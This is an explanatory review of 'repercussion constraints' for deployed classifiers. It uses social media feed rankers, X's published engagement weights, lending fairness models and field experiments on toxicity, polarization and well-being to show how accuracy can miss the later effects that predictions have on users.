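# Repercussion constraints: limiting what a deployed classifier does to its users

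## What is a repercussion of a prediction, and why does accuracy miss it?

A repercussion constraint limits what a machine learning model does to people once someone acts on its predictions. The idea comes from work on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. A classifier might sort emails into spam and not spam, loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay, or posts into those a given user will and won't click. Engineers build a classifier from past cases. Each case has features (X), the facts available at the time of prediction, and a label (Y), the outcome the classifier should predict. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction (Ŷ) equals Y. Engineers estimate it by holding back some of the past cases, called the validation set, and checking what share of them the finished classifier gets right.

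Accuracy works well as a score for forecasts that nobody acts on. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't change whether it rains. But many classifiers make predictions that determine what happens to a person, such as whether a bank lends to them or which posts they see in a feed. Two years later, a loan may have left the borrower better or worse off, and the label, which records whether they repaid, captures only part of that effect.

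In social media feeds, decisions follow especially directly from predictions. X (formerly Twitter) ranks its For You feed with a model that predicts engagement for each post, meaning recorded actions such as likes, replies, shares and watch time. Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* reports that X published the working weights for this ranking on 13 August 2026, and that copying a link counts forty times as much as a like. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* goes through the code and explains that the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request. The model makes about sixty predictions per post, including how likely the user is to like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author or report it, and how many seconds they will look at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the products. After some adjustments, such as a discount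 for posts from accounts the user does not follow, it sorts the posts by score, and about 35 end up in the feed.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Take two posts and only two of the sixty terms, with the August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. A photo of a dog has a 10% predicted chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. An angry post about a local election has chances of 4% and 3%, and scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17. The angry post goes first. (The weights date quickly. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code from 4 December 2026, puts the like at 0.708.)

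If the model had put the chance of a reply to the angry post at 1%, the dog post would have come first, and the user would have had a different morning. In this sense, a prediction that decides what people see is an action as well as a forecast. But the actions JOPR lists are all things the user might do with the post or its author right then, and they don't cover what happens to the user afterwards.

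### The definition and the data record

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, call that later effect a repercussion (R) and define it as a "real-valued, instance-specific quantity" that someone can observe after a model has gone into use and its predictions have shaped decisions. In their running example, a platform picks posts using a classifier that predicts which type of content will keep a user on the platform longest. The repercussion is the number of times that user later interacts with extremist content.

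Under this definition, harm that nobody can put a number on is not a repercussion. A repercussion must also belong to a single instance, which excludes the political mood of a country but allows a change in one user's sentiment. The instance is usually a person, but it can also be something like a police district. In another of the paper's examples, a police department uses predictions of reoffending to pick a prevention strategy for each district, and the repercussion is the later incarceration rate. Smaller values are better by convention, so desirable quantities such as savings have their sign flipped.

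Weber and colleagues treat a label as a fact about the user that holds whatever the model predicts, whereas a repercussion may change with the prediction. Timing does not distinguish the two, because labels also arrive late. A click follows the prediction by seconds, and a default follows the loan by months.

The data then consist of one record per user, (X, Y, Ŷ, R). Four invented records for the content example might look like this:

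| User | Features (X) | Label (Y): content that would hold the user longest | Prediction (Ŷ) | Repercussion (R): later interactions with extremist content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows news accounts | Politics | Politics | 3 |
| 2 | Follows football clubs | Sport | Sport | 0 |
| 3 | Follows both | Sport | Politics | 1 |
| 4 | Follows news accounts | Politics | Politics | 0 |

Three of the four predictions match the label, so accuracy is 75%. The average repercussion is 1. Accuracy would still be 75% whatever numbers were in the last column, because the calculation doesn't use that column. The worst outcome in the table belongs to user 1, for whom the prediction was correct, so removing the errors would not remove the repercussions.

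User 1's three interactions in the table followed a prediction of politics, and nobody observed what would have happened after a prediction of sport. We therefore have to estimate a new model's repercussions from records that an older model produced.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose 100 users would each click whichever of two posts the feed shows them, one heated and one calm. The first model always predicts that the user will click the heated post, so the feed shows that one. The second always predicts the calm post, so the feed shows that one instead. A prediction counts as correct if the user clicks the post shown. All 100 users click in both cases, so both models are 100% accurate.

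Now suppose that 50% of users who see the heated post later interact with extremist content, compared with 20% of those who see the calm one. Let R be 1 for a user who does and 0 otherwise. The average repercussion is 0.5 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. If a platform switched from the second to the first, 30 more users would interact with extremist content, but its accuracy would stay the same.

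Neither more data nor a better model would help, because the two models would tie on a million users just as they tie on 100, and both are already perfectly accurate. A model that picks the heated post with probability p is also 100% accurate, and its average repercussion is 0.2 + 0.3p, which can fall anywhere between those of the two models. If training optimizes only accuracy, the model's position in that range is accidental.

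Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties are arguably worse. If one of the 100 users would click only the heated post, the first model is still 100% accurate, but the second drops to 99%. An engineer who selects on accuracy now has a reason to pick the first, which gains one click but puts 30 more users in contact with extremist content.

Rankers already contain negative terms. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* counts in the formula's favour. The August 2026 code has terms for mutes, blocks and reports. But these terms are all predictions of how the user will react to the post. A user who enjoys the heated post, clicks it and looks for more like it won't press any of those buttons.

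These percentages are made up. They show that accuracy could hide such an effect, but not whether real feeds have one.

### How a repercussion differs from a fairness measure

Researchers have known for a long time that accuracy leaves things out, and the fairness literature supplies many additional measures. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, is a typical one. For two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, it requires that

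Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

In lending, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means that the bank predicts repayment and lends. The condition requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. If 80 out of 100 such people in one group get a loan and only 60 out of 100 in the other do, the classifier violates the condition.

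Hardt and colleagues call measures like this "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of label, group and prediction. If each has two possible values, an auditor can count the eight combinations on a validation set before the model has made a decision about anyone. Demographic parity, an older criterion that requires equal selection rates in both groups, is also oblivious.

Neither equal opportunity nor demographic parity distinguishes the two models in the example above, although contact with extremist content is 50% under one and 20% under the other. If the 100 users are split into two groups of 50, everyone in both groups would click with either model, and the model predicts this correctly, so equal opportunity holds. Both groups also get the same post at the same rate, so demographic parity holds too.

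Weber and colleagues are right, with two qualifications, that one can determine a static fairness measure from a validation set, while measuring a repercussion requires deployment and observation. First, old data also reflect old decisions. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) builds this problem into one of its cost measures. Second, the deployed model need not be the one under evaluation, but some model must already have acted on people, and someone must have recorded what followed.

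### Where the idea comes from

The general worry predates its application to classifiers. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described it as the problem of negative side effects. Their example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because an objective that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. Even a tiny advantage for the task can then justify a large disruption, as happened with the one extra click above. They argued that the designer should have written down something closer to "perform task X" subject to common-sense constraints.

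Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general solution that would not need a list of every possible harm. A repercussion constraint is less general, because someone has to name the quantity in advance and measure it, and the method offers no protection against harms that nobody thought to record. This narrower scope makes the problem much more tractable. Amodei and colleagues also thought that systems which only output recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". That seems fair where a person weighs each recommendation before acting on it, but it fits a feed badly, since the recommendation is already on the screen when the user first sees it.

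For classifiers, the key paper is Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) places among the earliest technical work on fairness over time. It asks whether fairness criteria actually help the groups they are supposed to protect. A bank sets a credit-score cut-off for each of two groups. Borrowers who repay see their score go up, and borrowers who default see it go down. The average change in a group's score is

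Δμ = Σ p(x) · a(x) · Δ(x),

where the sum runs over all scores x, p(x) is the share of the group with score x, a(x) is the share of those people to whom the bank lends, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at x.

The main result is that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A bank that only maximizes profit never lowers it, under the mild assumption that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

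In their simulation, Liu and colleagues assumed that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default takes away 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. In one setting, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. It would therefore turn away people whose chance of repayment is between two thirds and 80%, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. A fairness criterion can help by making the bank lend to people in this range, but any loans it adds below two thirds lower the borrowers' scores on average.

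Demographic parity can lower the disadvantaged group's expected credit score when that group is small. The bank makes most of its profit from the larger group, so it sets the common lending rate near the one that suits that group. To match that rate in the smaller group, it has to lend to people with much lower scores. Liu and colleagues simulated this using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18% of the population. Demographic parity lowered the Black group's expected score, while equal opportunity left it about where profit maximization did. When they set the bank's loss on a default at ten times its profit on a repaid loan, neither criterion lowered the score.

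Neither equal opportunity nor demographic parity is always better for the disadvantaged group. The paper also describes cases in which equal opportunity leads the bank to lend less to that group than it would if it only maximized profit, and cases in which equal opportunity harms the group while demographic parity helps it. If the bank underestimates the group's scores, both criteria look better, because the bank was already lending too little.

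The weak point is Δ(x). The simulation uses real scores, but the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and it doesn't use any borrower's later score. Liu and colleagues say that their approach depends on an accurate model of outcomes. One can at least guess at such a model for a loan, but it is much harder to know where to start when modeling a post's effect on someone's politics.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a formula linking predictions to their later effects. Its algorithm, ELF, instead uses records of what happened to people after an earlier classifier's predictions, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after the bank's decision. The paper still called these effects "delayed impact", counted larger values as better, and presented ELF as a fairness method. *Beyond Prediction* presents ELF's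 2025 successor, THEIA, which uses much the same mathematics with the sign reversed. This paper uses the word "repercussion", takes a social media feed as its running example, and allows limits on any measurable effect, including effects unrelated to differences between groups. Both algorithms return a new model only if the old data give enough confidence that it respects the limit.

In November 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues studied the trade-off between a lender's losses and fairness, which people usually estimate from historical data. They showed that a policy with the best available trade-off before deployment can end up worse than a fairer policy on one measure and no better on the other, once each policy has changed the population it is applied to. When they measured the lender's losses by its classification errors, some of the improvement after deployment came from applicants becoming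 less qualified. An applicant whose finances have collapsed is easy to reject correctly, so a lender's accuracy can rise because its earlier decisions left people worse off.

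## Why does a feed ranker's output affect users beyond the click it predicts?

A feed ranker treats a reaction as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. On social media it fails fairly often, especially for political posts. A platform that maximizes engagement can therefore show users posts they don't value, and any after-effects may come from something they didn't want to see.

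### What users react to and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user whether each tweet was political, what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked how the user now felt about each political side.

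The chronological set is needed because people choose whom they follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, and earlier studies that found more engagement with angry posts could not separate the effect of that choice from the algorithm's effect.

Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much scores vary) overall and by 0.75 SD among political tweets. Of the political tweets it selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. Users felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

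Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranker slightly higher overall than chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they rated the political tweets it chose lower (0.18 SD). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. The ranking is therefore an improvement when measured by time spent, even though users prefer the political tweets they would see without it.

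One possible remedy is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a user's roughly twenty tweets as 1 (wants more like it), 0 (indifferent) or −1 (does not), and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own selection. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common as in Twitter's selection. Tweets in the simulated feed left users happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's did, but the two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made users feel about either political side.

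This may be partly an artefact of the small pool. Twitter's ranking had supplied about half of the twenty tweets, and polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce among them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not fill up with tweets from the reader's own side. They also point out that in research on Facebook, which defined groups by race or religion, ranking by stated preference instead reduced exposure to the user's own group. People may be more deliberate about avoiding political opponents than other outsiders.

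What users want also depends on how one asks. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations that fit what people actually want with ones that fit what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose recommendations that fit their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but the ones that fit their ideal preferences left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave users controls for weighting the values they wanted in their feeds, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the users' existing engagement-driven ones.

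### Likes and replies point in different directions

Engagement includes different actions, and some reflect a user's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used each user's answers to determine how that user ranked 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the user followed, and worked out which values made X more likely to promote a post into the For You feed.

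They then compared how each user ranked a set of values with how common those values were in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean they were reversed. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people broadly follow accounts that share their values. For the values that X amplified, it was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication, so the evidence of a mismatch is solid for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

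Users' own behaviour offers a possible explanation. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values in both parties (0.22 to 0.41), while replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People seem to like and repost what they agree with, and to reply partly to argue. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary, describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That overstates the finding, because replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions.

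Rare actions can matter a lot if the ranker gives them enough weight. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. With the August 2026 weights, it counts ten times as much. Epstein and colleagues suggest that weighting replies heavily could create a loop in which a user argues with a post, the system predicts more replies to similar posts and shows more of them, and the user argues again.

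The loop is an inference, because Epstein and colleagues observed feeds without changing them. They say their explanation still needs a causal test with more data. They recorded only about 65 replies, or 6.8% of the 961 actions by 149 people.

Some support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, or posts that provoke anger to get a response. He said X had known that people who replied angrily were then shown more such posts. In July 2026, X multiplied the reply term by 15 for posts from friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier was in a position to know, but outsiders can't check the size of that reduction.

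### Toxic posts raise engagement, with mixed effects on welfare

One defence of the ranker is that people who argue online enjoy arguing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this kind of defence with 4,120 American adults, who thought they were trying out for a job transcribing social media posts. In a practice round, some participants saw a toxic post and the others saw a mild version of it. In one pair, changing a single word turned a racist statement into "I hate Mondays". The other pair contrasted an obscene insult with "You are very misguided". Everyone could click to see three comments under the post, though clicking took time and earned nothing.

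About 34% of participants clicked, and a toxic post raised the rate by 6.1 percentage points, or 18% of the average. The researchers also asked how much money each participant would want for transcribing 100 similar posts. If the extra clicks meant that people liked toxic posts, they should have accepted less money. Participants asked for 62 cents more after the racist post than after its mild version, on an average of roughly $13.60, and about the same after the obscene post as after its mild version. They rated the racist post less entertaining than its mild version, and the obscene post more entertaining.

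The 62 cents is weak evidence because it loses statistical significance if one excludes the pilot participants or keeps only those who passed every comprehension check. It is safer to conclude that toxicity made people click more but did not make them accept a lower price in either case. A ranker that records only clicks can't distinguish users who were amused from users who were appalled but clicked anyway.

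The same researchers ran a field experiment in which 742 people installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.3 from a random part of the group. The score is a program's estimate of the share of people who would call a text toxic. This removed about 7% of what the platforms tried to show these users. They spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there, though an overall index of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations. They also spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other social sites, mainly those, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. So a platform that trains its ranker on engagement will tend to keep showing toxic posts even if nobody there wants it to.

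The most direct evidence so far suggests that hiding toxic posts can leave users worse off. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment of hiding such posts, this time with 664 users on Facebook, X and Reddit, and added standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Symptoms rose by 0.15 SD among people whose extension hid toxic posts, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still higher twelve weeks after the start. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts does not by itself explain the increase.

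Users also became lonelier when the extension hid toxic posts, especially if their feeds contained more posts from peers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that the filter cut people off from what those around them were talking about. That explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation, because the experiment randomized only the filter. Either way, a platform that limited toxic posts to protect its users' mental health could have made it worse, so limiting a feed's content is no substitute for limiting the repercussion itself.

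### A better objective does not remove the problem

Even a platform whose objective was exactly what each user values would have to learn those values from users' reactions. Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* that this alone can skew what people see.

The platform's choice of what to show can be modeled as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each of T rounds, the platform shows a user one item. Each item i has a loss, which is lower the more the user values the item, and a feedback rate fᵢ, which is the probability that the user visibly reacts. The platform observes the loss only if the user reacts. It tries to minimize its regret, which is its total expected loss minus the expected loss from showing the best item every time. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its regret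 per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

An item's feedback rate is separate from its value to users. Someone may find a clear explanation of a tax rule very useful and move on without responding, but may answer a provocation whether they value it or not.

Take two items that a user values equally. One is a calm explainer with a feedback rate of 0.1, and the other is a heated argument with a rate of 0.5. Suppose that the underlying algorithm picks each of them equally often. It still needs a rule for how long to go on showing an item once it has picked it, since the first showing may bring no reaction. Dai and colleagues analyse three such rules:

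- Repeat the item until the user reacts. On average this takes 1/f showings, which is 10 for the explainer and 2 for the argument.
- Show every item for a block of fixed length, 3 ln T / f*, where f* is no higher than the lowest feedback rate. With T = 22,000 and f* = 0.1, the block is 300 showings, which makes at least one reaction practically certain.
- Multiply that block by 1 + f, which gives 330 showings for the explainer and 450 for the argument.

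The last column of the table below uses the same invented rates of later contact with extremist content as the earlier example of two equally accurate models, 20% after a calm post and 50% after a heated one. We assume that each showing reaches a different but similar user.

| Rule | Showings per pick (calm / heated) | Heated share of showings | Reactions per pick (calm / heated) | Average repercussion |
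|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat until a reaction | 10 / 2 | 17% | 1 / 1 | 0.25 |
| Equal blocks | 300 / 300 | 50% | 30 / 150 | 0.35 |
| Blocks that grow with f | 330 / 450 | 58% | 33 / 225 | 0.37 |

Regret is zero in every row because the user values the two items equally. Regret therefore doesn't distinguish the three rules, just as accuracy didn't distinguish the two classifiers. But the heated argument gets between 17% and 58% of the showings, depending on the rule, and the average repercussion changes with that share.

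Under the first rule, the ranker shows the calm item five times as often as the heated one because the calm item draws fewer reactions, which is the opposite of what critics of engagement would expect. The direction of the effect depends on how the algorithm treats showings that get no reaction, which engineers may well have chosen for speed or convenience.

A ranker has less control over how many reactions an item collects than over how often it shows the item. Dai and colleagues proved that under any low-regret algorithm, there are cases where an item collects more reactions when its feedback rate rises. If the item is the best one, the algorithm has to show it in nearly every round, and its expected number of reactions is its feedback rate times the number of showings. Over 22,000 rounds, that is about 2,200 reactions at a rate of 0.1 and about 11,000 at a rate of 0.5. Authors who watch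 their reaction counts would then have a reason to write more provocatively, even on a platform whose objective is exactly what users value. The proof doesn't address whether authors do respond this way.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. When one item is clearly better than the rest, a no-regret algorithm ends up showing it almost all the time, so the skew towards or away from the others mostly occurs while the algorithm is learning. Feeds constantly receive new posts, so that period arguably never ends. But these are theorems about a simplified platform, and the work doesn't establish which of the three rules, if any, a commercial ranker resembles. The evidence on engagement is a much stronger account of what is wrong with feeds today, while the theorems are mainly a reason not to expect a better objective to fix everything.

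### What people see changes what they do next

A skewed feed has a repercussion only if seeing a post changes something afterwards. In the field experiment with 742 users, the extension hid toxic posts from randomly chosen participants but did not alter what they wrote. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter relative to the average. Because the assignment was random, this effect is causal. It also extends to other users, who read what the participants write.

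The toxicity figure is an average over what people wrote, so it isn't simply a result of their writing less. By contrast, Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India, found that users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts altogether, and less because they became less likely to share a toxic post. If a platform defines its repercussion as a count of harmful actions, the count will fall whenever users lose interest and leave.

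Exposure also changes whom people follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week randomized experiment from the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts. They kept following those accounts when the algorithm was off, so the accounts' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. A single recommendation can therefore add posts to someone's feed for months, and measuring only on the day of the recommendation would miss nearly all of them.

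Gauthier and colleagues argue that these follows explain why switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effect on political attitudes. This explanation is reasonable, but the randomization alone does not establish it, because the experiment assigned people to feeds and let them choose which accounts to follow.

The same mechanism complicates the Twitter audit, which used a chronological timeline as its baseline. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking will have influenced over time which accounts people follow, but they did not measure this. If Twitter's ranking had already led users to follow angrier accounts, some of its effect was present in both timelines and cancelled out, so the true difference is larger than the one they reported.

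Together, these findings suggest a longer loop in which the ranking changes what people see, which changes what they write and whom they follow, which in turn changes the data the platform uses to train its next ranker. Experiments support the steps from exposure to writing and following. The evidence that users' reactions then make the feed more provocative comes from Epstein and colleagues' correlations and Bier's account, and none of these experiments followed the same users through the whole loop.

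## How large are the effects that field experiments have measured?

Researchers have altered the real feeds of thousands of people and then asked them about their politics and their mood. On average, the effects are small. Where political attitudes shifted, they moved by roughly 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations, or about two points on a 100-point scale, and many other outcomes did not change.

If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD moves the middle person in a group of 100 to where the 55th used to be. A shift of 0.03 SD moves them to where the 51st used to be. The 100-point scale is a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their feelings towards supporters of a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side. In one six-month experiment on American users, the gap averaged 40 points.

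### Switching the whole algorithm on or off

The simplest test replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one. Academics working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the switch substantially changed how much political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related Meta experiments, which separately limited reshared posts, demoted posts from like-minded sources and removed political ads. None of them detectably changed polarization either.

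The chronological-feed experiment took ranking away from people who were already used to it, so it could not show what happens when someone starts using a ranked feed. These results are therefore only limited evidence that ranking matters little for attitudes.

The 2023 experiment on X tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment. Of these, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so roughly half of each group switched feeds.

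Switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 percentage points lower among those who switched. Engagement rose by 0.14 SD.

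Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. That half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so a lack of data does not explain the result.

Neither switch significantly changed well-being or a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. For users who switched the algorithm on, the estimated effect on the combined measure was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was roughly 0.035 SD, so the experiment could have missed a change of 0.03 SD.

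Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow, whose posts keep appearing once the algorithm is off. Users who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who did not, from a base of 8%. To see whether this mattered, the researchers looked at users' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been assigned. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. No such difference existed before the experiment, and switching the algorithm off did not produce one. The 60% figure is imprecise because the feed data come from the 599 participants who ran a browser extension at the end.

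The other possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed are unusual. They were slightly older than the other users, more often had a degree, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to match the two groups on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The 0.12 SD effect was also measured in people who had opted out of the algorithm, so a typical new user might respond more or less strongly.

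If the explanation based on follows is right, the Meta result is less reassuring than it looks, because Facebook users who lost the ranking would still have followed the accounts it had led them to. Experiments that took people off Facebook are consistent with this explanation. One reduced political polarization in 2018. Another, in 2020, reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though that effect missed the preregistered threshold for significance. But leaving Facebook removes everything on it, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of ranking alone.

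### Changing which posts the ranking favours

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways. On X in 2023, the chronological feed had far more news, less entertainment and fewer posts by activists, while its share of conservative posts was only about three percentage points lower. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) isolated a single factor, political hostility. It used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts participants normally saw were hostile by this measure.

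In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users completed the ten-day study. Their browser extension changed nothing for the first three days, then reordered the feeds of those in the treatment groups for the remaining seven. The study consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

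The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But feelings shifted in the predicted direction in two separate samples, one warmer and one colder, which is harder to explain by chance. Short surveys inside the feed showed similar shifts with stronger statistical support. Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

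A 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size, which is odd, because the cut should have mattered much more if every hostile post did equal damage. The intervals are too wide to conclude much from this. The inserted posts may each have done more damage because they all took the participant's side, whereas the posts that the extension pushed down came from both sides.

Anger and sadness changed faster than attitudes, and the changes faded sooner. In surveys shown inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more were angrier and sadder by about the same amounts. By the day after the study, the differences in emotion were no longer significant.

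Stray and colleagues tried a wider range of changes for longer. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankers to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 American users. Each participant got one of the five rankers or, in the control group, the platforms' own ranking. The table gives each ranker's effects, with an asterisk for those statistically significant at the 5% level.

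| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes per day) | X (minutes per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
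| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that cut across party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
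| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

All five rankers had negative estimates for polarization, and together they lowered the polarization index by 0.027 SD. The index combines the thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, since 1.5 degrees is less than 4% of the average gap.

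They also compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. About half of the 1.5 came from participants cooling towards their own side, so the comparable figure is probably closer to 0.7 degrees.

Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much the other party supports violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. With ten primary outcomes, an occasional significant result can be expected by chance, and the fall in polarization would not be significant after a standard correction for ten tests. But reducing polarization was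 the main purpose of four of the five rankers, so this was not just whichever of the ten outcomes happened to be significant. I think the effect is likely real but not firmly established.

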